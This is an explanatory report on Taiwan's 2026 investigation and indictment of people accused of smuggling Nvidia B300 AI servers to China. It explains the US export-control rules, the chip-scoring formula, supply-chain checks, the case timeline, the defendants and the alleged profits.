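# Taiwan's investigation of Nvidia AI servers smuggled to China

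## What the rules forbid and how a lawful server sale works

In May 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, detained three men on suspicion of using forged documents to send AI servers to China. On August 24 they indicted nine people, including a manager at Nvidia, the American company that designs the servers' chips, and two former employees of Super Micro Computer, Inc. (Supermicro), the California company that made the servers. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China and another 56 never left Taiwan, the Associated Press reported in *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

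An AI server is a computer that uses several high-end AI chips to train or run AI models in a data center. The servers in the Taiwanese case contain the B300, an Nvidia chip that US rules bar from sale to China without a license. A standard B300 server has eight of these chips on a single board, which Nvidia sells to server makers as the HGX B300. The server maker adds ordinary processors, storage, networking and cooling. Each server in the case cost more than NT$10 million, or about US$312,000, according to prosecutors cited by Asia Times.

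An export control is a law that requires government permission to send certain goods to certain places, buyers or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on chips. Its reasons are mostly military. Its most recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists better weapons, cyber-espionage, sabotage of networks and disinformation among the uses of advanced models that concern the Bureau. Chips are also more practical to control than trained models, because anyone can copy a model but very few factories can make the chips. The vast majority of that manufacturing happens in Taiwan, as Bloomberg noted in *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align with US* (2026).

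### The US controls since 2022

The Bureau first restricted advanced computing chips in October 2022, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license for export to China if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with neighboring chips. Nvidia responded with versions for Chinese customers that were just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Bureau closed this loophole with a second rule under the same title (2023), which rewrote entry 3A090, the US control list's entry for advanced chips, to be based on processing power.

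Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company takes delivery in Tokyo or Jakarta. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau issued guidance reminding exporters of this, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Exporters needed the reminder because of confusion over a different rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for the strongest chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. For those eighteen months, the published regulations differed from the ones being enforced, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm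 Morrison Foerster, described a lack of clarity about which parts still applied.

The rule that ended the confusion took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for shipments to five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also restricts the remote use of chips in foreign data centers. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can still receive chips in the five countries without a license if the exporter reports the sale. Prosecutors say that 50 of the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case went through Indonesia. Those servers moved before the rule took effect, when the Bureau was not enforcing any license requirement for a genuine Indonesian buyer without a Chinese parent.

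The US government has twice loosened the controls for particular chips. The first was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay under the 2023 limits. The government began requiring licenses for it anyway in April 2025, then let some sales resume later that year. The second was the H200, which is much stronger. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Neither exception covers the B300.

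### Scoring a B300

Entry 3A090 ranks chips by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau printed the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and running a neural network consists largely of repeating this step. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the speed the manufacturer advertises, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for numbers with a decimal point).

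Bit length is how many bits are in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the bit length puts the speeds on one scale. In the Bureau's example, a chip performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, and both work out to 4,800.

Two further instructions matter for the B300. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The score must also be based on the chip's speed for "dense" calculations. Manufacturers often advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data.

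A data-center chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

Nvidia publishes the B300's speeds for the whole eight-chip board. At 4 bits, the board reaches 108 petaflops (108,000 TFLOPS) in dense calculations, or 13,500 TFLOPS per chip. Multiplying that by the number of bits gives 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. At 8 bits, Nvidia lists 72 petaflops with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 36 petaflops, or 4,500 TFLOPS per chip, which gives 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The table compares these results with the scores that Introl, a data-center contractor, gave in *BIS Reverses Course* for the H200 and for the MI325X, a rival chip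 from the American company AMD.

| Chip | Dense speed (TFLOPS) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| MI325X | 1,300 | 16 | 20,800 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |

The B300's official score is therefore about 54,000, more than eleven times the threshold. Even the lowest figure on the chip's datasheet gives a score at least seven times the threshold, so the choice of figure does not change the result. The chip is controlled on TPP alone, which makes the density test irrelevant. A server that contains the chip is controlled too, without adding up the scores of its eight chips.

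The H200 exception uses the same scale. In January 2026 the Bureau published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that allows case-by-case review of some license applications for China. These applications previously faced a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X falls just under the TPP limit. The B300 has more than two and a half times the permitted TPP, and its memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second is also over the limit. A seller may still apply for a license to export the B300 to China but should expect a refusal, which is what press reports mean when they call the chip "banned" there.

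Even the H200 can be sold to China only under strict conditions. The exporter must certify that Chinese sales will not delay any order from an American customer. The total processing power it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to users of the same product in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also conduct tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment. The government collects money from the sales through this testing requirement. JD Supra, a legal news service, described the President's announcement as allowing sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) in The Computer & Internet Lawyer, chips that enter the United States for testing would presumably owe a 25 percent tariff.

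The review also covers only exports from the United States. A seller in Taiwan that applied to ship H200 servers straight to Shanghai would still face the presumption of denial. According to Asia Times, as of May 2026 the Chinese government had pressed local firms to buy domestic chips instead, and no H200 had gone to China under the policy.

### How US law reaches a sale in Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and Taiwanese firms assemble many of the servers that use them. A server could go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese data center without entering the United States. The US has jurisdiction over such a sale under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

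Chip designers use American design software and chip factories use American equipment, so a finished AI chip counts as the "direct product" of US technology even when a Taiwanese company made it in Taiwan. If the chip also meets the performance test, both the chip and any server containing it are "subject to" the US Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau has added to these direct product rules over the years, most recently with two that the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) summarized in December 2024. The rule for advanced computing goods applies to every destination country, and Morrison Foerster considered it a major development that the Bureau kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule.

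US export controls apply to Supermicro's servers whether they are assembled in California or Taiwan. A server made in California is an American product and remains subject to the controls after it reaches Taiwan, while one made in Taiwan is covered by the foreign direct product rule. The controls apply to the export from Taiwan, any later re-export from another country, and a transfer between two companies within one country.

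Being subject to the regulations does not by itself mean that a sale needs a license. That depends on where the server is going and who will operate it. These are the outcomes for a B300 server that leaves Taiwan after November 19, 2026, leaving aside the separate restriction on remote use:

| Destination | Who will operate the server | US license |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A Japanese company with no Chinese parent | Not necessary |
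| Japan | The subsidiary of a Chinese company | Necessary, with a presumption of denial |
| Indonesia | An Indonesian company with no Chinese parent | Necessary |
| Indonesia | The subsidiary of an American company | Not necessary, but the exporter must report the sale |
| Mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau | Anyone | Necessary, with a presumption of denial |

US regulators treat Hong Kong as part of China. According to the prosecutors, eight servers went to Japan, then to Hong Kong and from there to the mainland. If that account is right, the shipment broke US rules as soon as the servers left Japan for Hong Kong without a license, even if no one could prove that they reached the mainland.

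A breach of US rules is still not a crime in Taiwan. The US government can put foreign companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, or temporarily prohibit exports to them, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Those charges can be enforced only against people American police can reach. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two associates over a separate alleged route to China. Police arrested two of the three in California, and the third was still at large as of late May.

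Taiwanese courts apply Taiwanese law. Taiwan has a permit law of its own for strategic high-tech commodities, but as Bloomberg described the position in June 2026, Taiwan did not treat the unauthorized export of AI chips to China as a crime. Officials could warn a seller that the deal might break US rules. To go further, prosecutors had to find an offense under some other Taiwanese law, which Bloomberg called a harder bar to meet. (The economics ministry now plans to bring Taiwan's rules into line with the foreign direct product rule, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*.)

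This is why the May detentions were for false documents. Nvidia and Supermicro are American companies and cannot knowingly release a B300 server for China without a license, so anyone who wants a server for a Chinese customer without one has to mislead them in writing about where it is going. Forging those documents can be a crime in Taiwan even when the export is not.

### From the chip designer to the customs office

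Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders sixteen B300 servers through a distributor in Taiwan. The Japanese company is the end user, the party that will operate the servers. The distributor owns them for a while but never runs them. US rules allow the sale without a license as long as the end user is real, has no Chinese parent and keeps the servers, so most of the work along the supply chain is checking these three conditions.

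The first duty falls to Nvidia, which designed the chip, knows its performance and so must say which entry on the control list applies. TSMC, which makes the chip, must presume that an advanced chip belongs in the strictest category unless it has acceptable evidence to the contrary, such as figures from a designer that the Bureau has approved. The B300's classification is not in dispute. Nvidia also has a role later in the supply chain. According to a document from the Keelung prosecutors, any Nvidia sale of high-end AI servers must pass a strict review, and an order for more than eight requires company staff to visit the customer. Prosecutors allege that the indicted Nvidia manager authorized the release of the B300 chips in this case.

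The server maker buys the chips, builds and tests the machines, and decides whom to sell them to. It runs its own checks on the buyer, and if it ships the goods abroad itself, it is the exporter and is responsible to the Bureau for the license. The extent of its responsibility after a distributor takes over is disputed. In May 2026 Supermicro said that it had sold the servers to an authorized reseller and that others had "deceptively acquired" them afterwards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia explains the export rules rigorously to all its partners and that Supermicro has to run its own company. Each company placed the failure one step further down the supply chain. Three months later prosecutors charged people from both companies, so the two statements are weak evidence of where the checks failed.

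The distributor is closest to the buyer and sees things that Nvidia and Supermicro may not, such as who pays the invoice and who calls about delivery. Its first duty is to tell its suppliers truthfully who the end user is, instead of presenting itself as the customer. If it exports the servers, it is responsible for obtaining any required US license, even if it is a Taiwanese company. It cannot protect itself by avoiding questions, because US regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. A distributor that strongly suspects the Japanese customer is buying for a Chinese one already knows enough to be in breach.

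The buyer signs an end-user statement declaring who will use the goods, where and for what. It must also disclose its owners, because a Chinese parent company would change whether the sale is lawful. Its obligations continue after delivery. If the Japanese company later sells four of its sixteen servers, it becomes the supplier in a new transaction and must ask the same questions about the new owner.

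The machines then need a data center, which the buyer may own or rent space in. The operator can confirm a few facts that are hard to fake for long, such as that the site has enough electricity and cooling for sixteen such servers, that the crates arrived, and that the machines are running. Under the November 2026 rule, data centers must also investigate their own customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The January rule on the H200 indicates how much the Bureau wants to know about a site when it is seriously considering a sale to China. The applicant must describe the site's physical security, explain how the operator screens its customers, and list the remote users in China and seven other countries.

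If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies for it before shipping the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes applications through an online system called SNAP-R and accepts paper forms only in special cases.

A customs broker then prepares the export declaration for the exporter, stating what the goods are, what they are worth, who will receive them and in which country. The broker is responsible for filing accurately, but works from the exporter's invoice and packing list and usually never sees the machines. The customs office checks the declaration against Taiwan's own control lists, asks for a Taiwanese permit where the law requires one, and can open the crates. Its officers enforce Taiwanese law, under which a missing US license is not by itself an offense but a false description of the cargo is. Prosecutors alleged such a false description in May.

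All these people are supposed to prevent diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a user or country other than the one on the papers. Diversion often involves transshipment, sending goods through a third country on the way to their destination. Transshipment is lawful, and ordinary freight changes ships in Singapore or Hong Kong every day. It helps smugglers because each leg has its own documents, so the Taiwanese declaration can list Japan or Indonesia and be accurate about the first stop. By the prosecutors' count, 58 of the 74 delivered servers passed through one of those two countries. The other 16 went directly to China, so officials who watched only the transit countries would have missed them.

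## The Taiwanese case from the first order to the indictment

Prosecutors trace the scheme to February 2025, fifteen months before the first arrests. They say the group got onto the whitelist that month, and only buyers on that list can be sold the controlled servers. They say a plan to export servers followed in July, and then three transactions, for 2, 64 and 64 machines. These dates and numbers come from *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), the fullest English account of the charges. It was published by Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of Taiwan's national Central News Agency.

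On paper, all 130 servers were to stay in Taiwan. Prosecutors say that false end-user documents listed a rented server facility there as the installation site, the Taipei Times reported. The location mattered because a sale for use in Taiwan, unlike one to China, did not need a US license.

The Taiwanese firm Flying Tiger was at the center of the alleged plan. Prosecutors found that it worked with distributors and the manufacturers' own sales staff to convince Supermicro that the machines would stay in Taiwan, according to *涉走私英伟达芯片至中国 台湾8人遭起诉* (大纪元, the Chinese edition of the Epoch Times, 2026). At Nvidia, prosecutors say, a manager surnamed Chang helped win approval to sell the 130 servers to a buyer that lacked the data-center space for them. They also accuse Chang of hiding that the money came from a Chinese entity, Constantin reported in *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager*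 (2026).

Nvidia staff must visit the customer for any order of more than eight servers. One of the three transactions was for two servers and required no visit. The other two were for 64 servers each, so the group needed a site that would pass an inspection.

The shipments began in 2026. *엔비디아 대만 법인 직원 등 AI칩 中 밀수출로 기소돼* (정, 2026), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported that 66 servers went to China through Indonesia and by other routes, and eight more through Japan and Hong Kong. These numbers fit the group's three transactions, one for two servers and two for 64 each. The transaction for two and one of those for 64 add up to 66. The eight servers that went through Japan and the 56 that customs officers stopped, which were also bound for a Japanese company, add up to 64. If the match is not a coincidence, the group delivered every server from two transactions and lost 56 of the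 64 in the third.

### The first arrests

On Wednesday, May 20, 2026, prosecutors sent coast guard investigators to search 12 homes and offices in Taipei, New Taipei, Taoyuan and Taichung. The investigators seized 50 AI servers, along with phones, computers, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million in cash, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. They also brought in three men surnamed You, Wang and Chen. (Taiwan News spelled You's name "Yu".)

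Prosecutors questioned the three men overnight and asked the Keelung District Court to detain them incommunicado. The court agreed on Thursday after a hearing, without ruling on their guilt. It found reason to suspect them of forgery and other crimes, and a risk that they would flee, tamper with evidence or collude with witnesses.

Prosecutors alleged at this stage that the three men knew about the US controls, bought dozens of servers in Taiwan and shipped some of them to Hong Kong by sea from a port in the north of the island. The men allegedly gave a false name for the goods on the export declaration and listed a country in Northeast Asia as the destination. More than ten servers had reached Hong Kong through a third location, according to prosecutors, who did not yet know whether any had gone on to mainland China. They said the buyers came from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau. They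 also linked the suspects to three companies, two of which they believed had taken part.

Other early reports differed on how many servers had left Taiwan. Hong Kong's The Standard reported that a spokesman for the prosecutors told the news agency AFP that some of the roughly 50 servers had cleared customs and left the island. Focus Taiwan counted the exported servers separately from the 50 that investigators had seized. That account fits the indictment better, since prosecutors now say 56 servers never left Taiwan.

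In the Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026), Bloomberg described the arrests as Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. On May 27, Bloomberg reported that prosecutors suspected at least one shipment had reached mainland China through Japan, according to people familiar with the investigation.

### A case of mistaken identity

*Taiwan suspects NVIDIA chips were smuggled to China*, The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's report, wrongly identified the three men in Keelung as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a senior vice president and co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. These men are the defendants in the separate American case of March 2026.

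They cannot be the men in Keelung. The surnames do not match, and the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* records that American officers arrested Liaw and Sun on the day the indictment became public and that Chang was a fugitive. The mix-up probably arose because many reports mentioned the two cases together. ABC News' *Taiwan prosecutors investigate 3 people over Nvidia chip smuggling to China* (2026), for example, did not name the three suspects in Taiwan, as the prosecutors had not, and then turned to the US charges against a Supermicro senior vice president and two others. In May, the Taiwanese prosecutors' spokesman said it was too early to know whether the cases were connected.

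Two different people in these cases have the surname Chang, which could cause the same confusion again. The fugitive in the American case worked for Supermicro, while the Chang whom Taiwanese prosecutors later charged works for Nvidia.

### From the buyers to the suppliers

In a statement on May 28, Supermicro (2026) said it was proud to have worked closely with the Taiwanese authorities and helped keep its systems out of China. A month later, the investigation expanded to include Supermicro employees.

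On Monday, June 29, investigators searched another 12 places, including the homes of six people and the premises of three companies, according to MLex's *Super Micro searched by Taiwan authorities as AI diversion probe widens* (2026), which drew on the prosecutors' official statement. The companies were Supermicro, the distributor Albatron Technology, and Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese telecommunications and data-center company. The next day, according to Lin, Yang and Chung's *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case*, the court ordered the detention of an Albatron vice president surnamed Lu and two managers from Supermicro's Taiwan branch, surnamed Wang and Lin. A Chief Telecom manager, also surnamed Wang, was released on bail of NT$100,000, and a Chief Telecom employee surnamed Chu on NT$50,000.

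On July 2 Supermicro denied that any government agency had searched its Taiwan office and described the week's events as evidence of its continuing cooperation, according to TechNews' *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案，美超微：台灣辦公室未被搜索* (2026). The prosecutors had listed Supermicro's office among the places they searched. Both sides may be describing the same visit, if Supermicro let the investigators in and does not regard that as a search. In August the company told the Associated Press that the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities.

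The court's order in May had mentioned forgery and unspecified other crimes. Prosecutors now suspected Lu and the two Supermicro managers of forgery and breach of trust, according to 葉 (2026), in *快訊／走私輝達晶片到中港澳 青雲主管、美超微2業務羈押禁見*. Breach of trust is the Taiwanese offense of harming someone whose affairs one manages, for unlawful gain or with intent to harm. It fits an employee who helps a customer deceive the employer, so the investigation was no longer only about outsiders deceiving the suppliers.

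Chief Telecom promised to comply fully with the investigation and to notify the authorities if it learned that a customer was breaking the law. It also reserved the right to sue media companies over false reports.

The investigation reached Nvidia on July 24, when investigators searched Chang's home and workplace. Prosecutors announced the searches four days later, and Taiwanese media identified Chang as an Nvidia employee, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026). Prosecutors suspected Chang of conspiring with Supermicro's Wang to issue false documents, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *美超微案風暴擴大⋯輝達也爆內鬼!涉偷渡「高階AI伺服器赴中」遭收押* (2026). Chang's detention brought the number of people in custody to seven.

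That summer, the Taiwanese outlet TechNews also relayed a claim about a much larger operation. According to *美中台三方勾結！具中共軍方背景金主主導走私輝達晶片三年狂撈百億* (2026), a female financier with ties to the Chinese military had funded the smuggling, with help from Taiwanese gangsters and technology executives, and the network had made NT$10 billion in three years. Accounts of the indictment do not repeat this claim, and the charges do not depend on a larger network, though one may exist. The indictment alleges a gain of about a fifteenth of the NT$10 billion, and the prosecutors' chronology begins only in February 2025.

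### Who is charged

The indictment followed on August 24, after three rounds of searches. Eight people, including Chang and the two former Supermicro managers, face charges over the export of the servers. A ninth faces charges in a related case about money that allegedly went missing from a distributor. Focus Taiwan counted only the first eight in its headline, while the Associated Press counted all nine.

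The distributor is Albatron. Prosecutors charged three people, surnamed Lin, Lu and Ho, under Taiwan's securities law with stripping the company of assets, according to SETN's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026). The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) called the charge embezzlement. Ho is probably the ninth defendant, since none of the seven people in custody had that name. This case concerns false invoices, and Focus Taiwan put the amount at NT$39.16 million, or about US$1.2 million.

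Both counts exclude a man surnamed Chen, who prosecutors say actually ran Flying Tiger and who is still wanted (葉, 2026, *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*). By late August, the investigation had produced nine defendants and one fugitive.

The prosecutors did not publish the defendants' full names, and several people in the case share a surname, so the table identifies them by firm and post.

| Surname | Firm and post | What happened |
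|---|---|---|
| Chang | Nvidia's Taiwan unit, senior sales manager | Detained in July, indicted in August |
| Wang | Supermicro's Taiwan branch, sales manager | Detained in June, indicted in August |
| Lin | Supermicro's Taiwan branch, manager | Detained in June, indicted in August |
| Lu | Albatron, vice president | Detained in June, indicted in August |
| You, Wang and Chen | Technology workers with links to three companies | Detained in May |
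| Wang | Chief Telecom, manager | Released on bail in June |
| Chu | Chief Telecom, employee | Released on bail in June |
| Ho | Charged in the case over Albatron's assets | Indicted in August |
| Chen | Flying Tiger, the person actually in charge | Wanted |

Focus Taiwan also named Chance See, Long Wins and Quintai among the firms in the case. The accused come from several stages of the sale, including the chip designer, the server maker, the distributor and the buyers. The prosecutors wrote in their statement that the defendants were "fully aware" of the strict internal controls at Nvidia and Supermicro and had "colluded with one another at various levels for enormous profit".

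If that is right, it changes what the case means for the companies' controls. Someone at each company was supposed to check whether the buyer was genuine, and a forged document is far more likely to pass that check when the employee who receives it already knows it is false. The allegation against the insiders most needs testing in court, because it depends on what each person knew.

### How the account changed between May and August

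In May the case appeared to involve about 60 servers, most of which investigators had seized, but by August it involved 130, and most of those had reached China.

| Date | Stopped in Taiwan | Sent abroad |
|---|---|---|
| May 21–22 | 50 | More than 10, to Hong Kong through a third location |
| May 27 | No new figure | At least one shipment, to mainland China through Japan |
| August 24 | 56 | 74, all delivered to Chinese customers |

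The small differences are hard to explain, but they do not affect the substance of the case. The number of servers stopped in Taiwan rose from 50 to 56, so investigators must have found or counted six more after the May searches. The number that went through Japan and Hong Kong fell from "more than 10" to eight.

The main change is the addition of 66 servers that prosecutors had not mentioned in May: 50 that went through Indonesia and 16 that went directly to China. The May searches seem to have uncovered only the last of the three transactions, the one that used Japan, so the authorities apparently learned about most of the group's successful shipments later. The account books, phones and computers that investigators seized that day may have led them to the earlier deliveries.

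The May and August versions both mention 50 servers, but they refer to different machines. Investigators held the 50 servers mentioned in May, while the 50 mentioned in August had gone through Indonesia and were beyond their reach.

Reports also differed on the chip. Lin and colleagues wrote in June that the seized servers contained the GB300, which combines B300-generation AI chips with an Nvidia central processor. The prosecutors named the B300 in their August documents. Both products are far above the US limit, so the mistake doesn't affect whether the export needed a license.

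### The alleged gains

Prosecutors put the illicit gain at more than US$21.2 million, which the Epoch Times gives as more than NT$670 million and Kyodo as 3.4 billion yen. It is unclear whether the figure is revenue (everything the Chinese customers paid) or profit (what was left after the group had paid for the servers).

Dividing the gain by the number of servers delivered gives:

US$21.2 million ÷ 74 = about US$286,000 per server

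In May prosecutors valued each server at about NT$10 million, which Focus Taiwan converted to US$312,500. If the US$21.2 million were revenue, the group would have sold each machine for about US$26,000 less than its market value in Taiwan. Smugglers would be unlikely to rent a facility, forge documents and set up a company in Japan to sell banned goods at a discount.

If the figure is profit, the group added US$286,000 to a cost of about US$312,500 and sold each server for roughly US$599,000. Revenue from the 74 servers would have been about US$44 million. A markup of more than 90 percent is large but believable for a product the customer could not buy legally.

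The US$21.2 million is therefore more likely to be profit than revenue, though the arithmetic does not prove it. The valuation of NT$10 million per server is a round number, and if the group paid less than about NT$9 million per server, it could have made money even if the US$21.2 million was revenue. Other reports estimate more than NT$10 million per server, which makes that less likely. The figure might also be the total that individual defendants received, such as commissions, and leave out money that went to others.

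The US$21.2 million, whatever it measures, cannot be the group's final profit if the group had already paid for the 56 servers that it failed to export. Those servers were worth US$17.5 million at the same valuation. Subtracting that from a profit of US$21.2 million would leave US$3.7 million for the whole scheme, before the costs of shipping and the rented facility. Stopping the 56 servers at the border could therefore have cancelled most of the group's earlier earnings.

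In June, Lin and colleagues wrote that the suspects had smuggled chips worth NT$700 million (US$21.99 million). That value corresponds to 70 servers at NT$10 million each. Investigators then knew of 50 seized servers and more than ten exported ones, so the figure probably included servers that never left Taiwan. It is close to the gain alleged in August, but this seems to be a coincidence, since the June figure is the value of the goods.

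### The case in December 2026

No news outlet had reported a verdict by early December 2026, so the prosecutors' claims about the whitelist, the false documents and the 74 deliveries remain allegations.

Nvidia representatives told Taiwanese political officials that they disagreed with the charges and that Chang should not be under investigation, Constantin wrote in November, citing a Bloomberg report. The officials replied that they had no role in the case. Nvidia also asked TSMC for advice, but TSMC declined to get involved. Chen Po-wen, a spokesman for the Keelung prosecutors, said the office knew nothing of Nvidia's contacts with the government.

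Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". The company does not deny that a diversion took place, and it attributes the alleged effort to employees of other companies. The dispute is over whether Chang approved the sale as part of the plan or was among those it deceived. Nvidia has an interest in the answer and has not published the evidence behind its conclusion. Chang faces up to five years in prison, and Bloomberg could not reach him for comment.

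Nvidia has since disclosed, in a December 4 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that it was re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Kyodo reported that this review may be connected to the Keelung case. Nvidia could find that the shipments broke US rules and still maintain that Chang knew nothing about it.

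## Checking the buyer and the place of installation

Nvidia and Supermicro released the servers only after Flying Tiger had passed their checks. Prosecutors describe four requirements, according to Focus Taiwan. The buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist and supply documents on the end user and end use, which both companies would verify. It could not resell the machines. For an order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the installation site.

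Some reports put that last threshold at eight or more. They include the Chinese-language *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), from Focus Taiwan's parent agency, and Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays the trade newspaper Digitimes. The difference would matter only to a buyer trying to stay below the limit, who would need 17 orders of eight to collect 130 servers. According to prosecutors, Nvidia and Supermicro approved all 130 at once and the servers were delivered in three stages, so a single inspection had to cover the whole quantity.

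### The whitelist

The whitelist should establish that the buyer is a real business with a use for the servers, the money to pay for them and no Chinese parent. Ordinary company records can show most of this: the registration, the shareholders up to the ultimate owner, recent audited accounts, and some sign that the firm has run similar machines before.

In *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises sellers to check whether a new customer was founded before or after October 2022, when the chip controls began, who owns it, and whether its line of business fits the order. Two of the eleven "red flags" in the guidance are a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022 and a customer that did but bought far more afterwards. Because of the AI boom that followed, a large share of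 honest buyers must fit one of these two descriptions, so these red flags are useful mainly in combination with other evidence.

When BIS issued this guidance on May 13, 2025, Flying Tiger had allegedly been on the whitelist for three months. Focus Taiwan says only that the firm got on it "through undisclosed means", which leaves open whether someone at Nvidia helped or the application was false.

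Flying Tiger sells servers, which should have raised a question in either case. Such a firm would plausibly buy 130 servers, but the whitelist was for buyers who had promised not to resell, so a reviewer would do better to ask whether the firm would plausibly run them itself.

The firm's finances were another warning sign. At about NT$10 million each, 130 servers cost NT$1.3 billion, or roughly US$40.6 million. Prosecutors accuse Chang of concealing that Flying Tiger did not have enough money, 王 reported. An order of that size would have been hard to reconcile with the firm's audited accounts or a letter from its bank. Allegedly, the original customer could not pay for even the first two servers, and Lu, the head of the distributor Albatron, referred Flying Tiger to a Chinese buyer.

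A buyer's website is easier to fake. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, some of the defendants created false websites, but it does not identify the companies the websites were for. BIS treats a customer with little or no online presence as a red flag, but a smuggler can quickly create a website to avoid raising it. Tax filings and company registers are better evidence because the buyer does not control them.

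Even a careful check of Flying Tiger's owners might have missed part of the plan. According to 王, prosecutors say the firm took control of a company in Japan in February 2025 to use as an intermediary that would hide where goods went next. BIS's ownership questions concern the customer's parent, so they would not reveal a foreign company that the customer itself controlled.

### The end-user statement and the ban on resale

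The end-user statement makes a named person answerable for what the buyer declares. BIS suggests asking for:

- the customer's role in the sale, for instance as purchaser or end user
- whether it will use the goods, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power
- the addresses for delivery and installation
- the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their parent companies
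- a signature with a name, title, telephone number, email address and date

A signed form is weak evidence by itself because a smuggler can lie on it, but a seller can check each detail with someone else. For example, the data center can confirm whether it has a tenant by the name given. A phone number from the wrong country is itself a warning sign.

Flying Tiger allegedly named itself as the end user. Prosecutors say that before the second delivery, the firm's president and the fugitive who actually ran it, both surnamed Chen, made another false statement to Supermicro's Taiwan branch to obtain 64 more servers. The branch then had a chance to ask whether the first two machines were running at the declared address.

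The ban on resale is meant to ensure that the company Nvidia and Supermicro checked is the one that uses the servers. As prosecutors describe it, the ban was stricter than BIS's suggested questions, which allow resale if the customer names the next buyer and passes on the US rules. But when the buyer signs, its promise is the only evidence that it will comply. Inspectors can look for the servers after delivery. Before then, the most telling evidence is the source of the money, because a firm that pays with a third party's funds is probably buying for that party.

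That evidence was hard for Supermicro to see because Flying Tiger ordered through Albatron. Sales through a distributor are normal, and the ban on resale did not apply to this one. Albatron also had a good reputation. *Albatron GM detained in Nvidia-linked Supermicro smuggling probe* (Chen, 2026) described it as one of Taiwan's most active authorized distributors of American technology brands. Domino Theory, citing Digitimes, reported that the use of a listed distributor kept Supermicro from looking into the real source of the money.

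If a Chinese company pays the customer's bill, its name appears in the distributor's bank records, but the manufacturer sees the name only if it asks. Lu was the person at Albatron who should have raised the alarm, but prosecutors allege that Lu helped find Chinese buyers for the first and second transactions.

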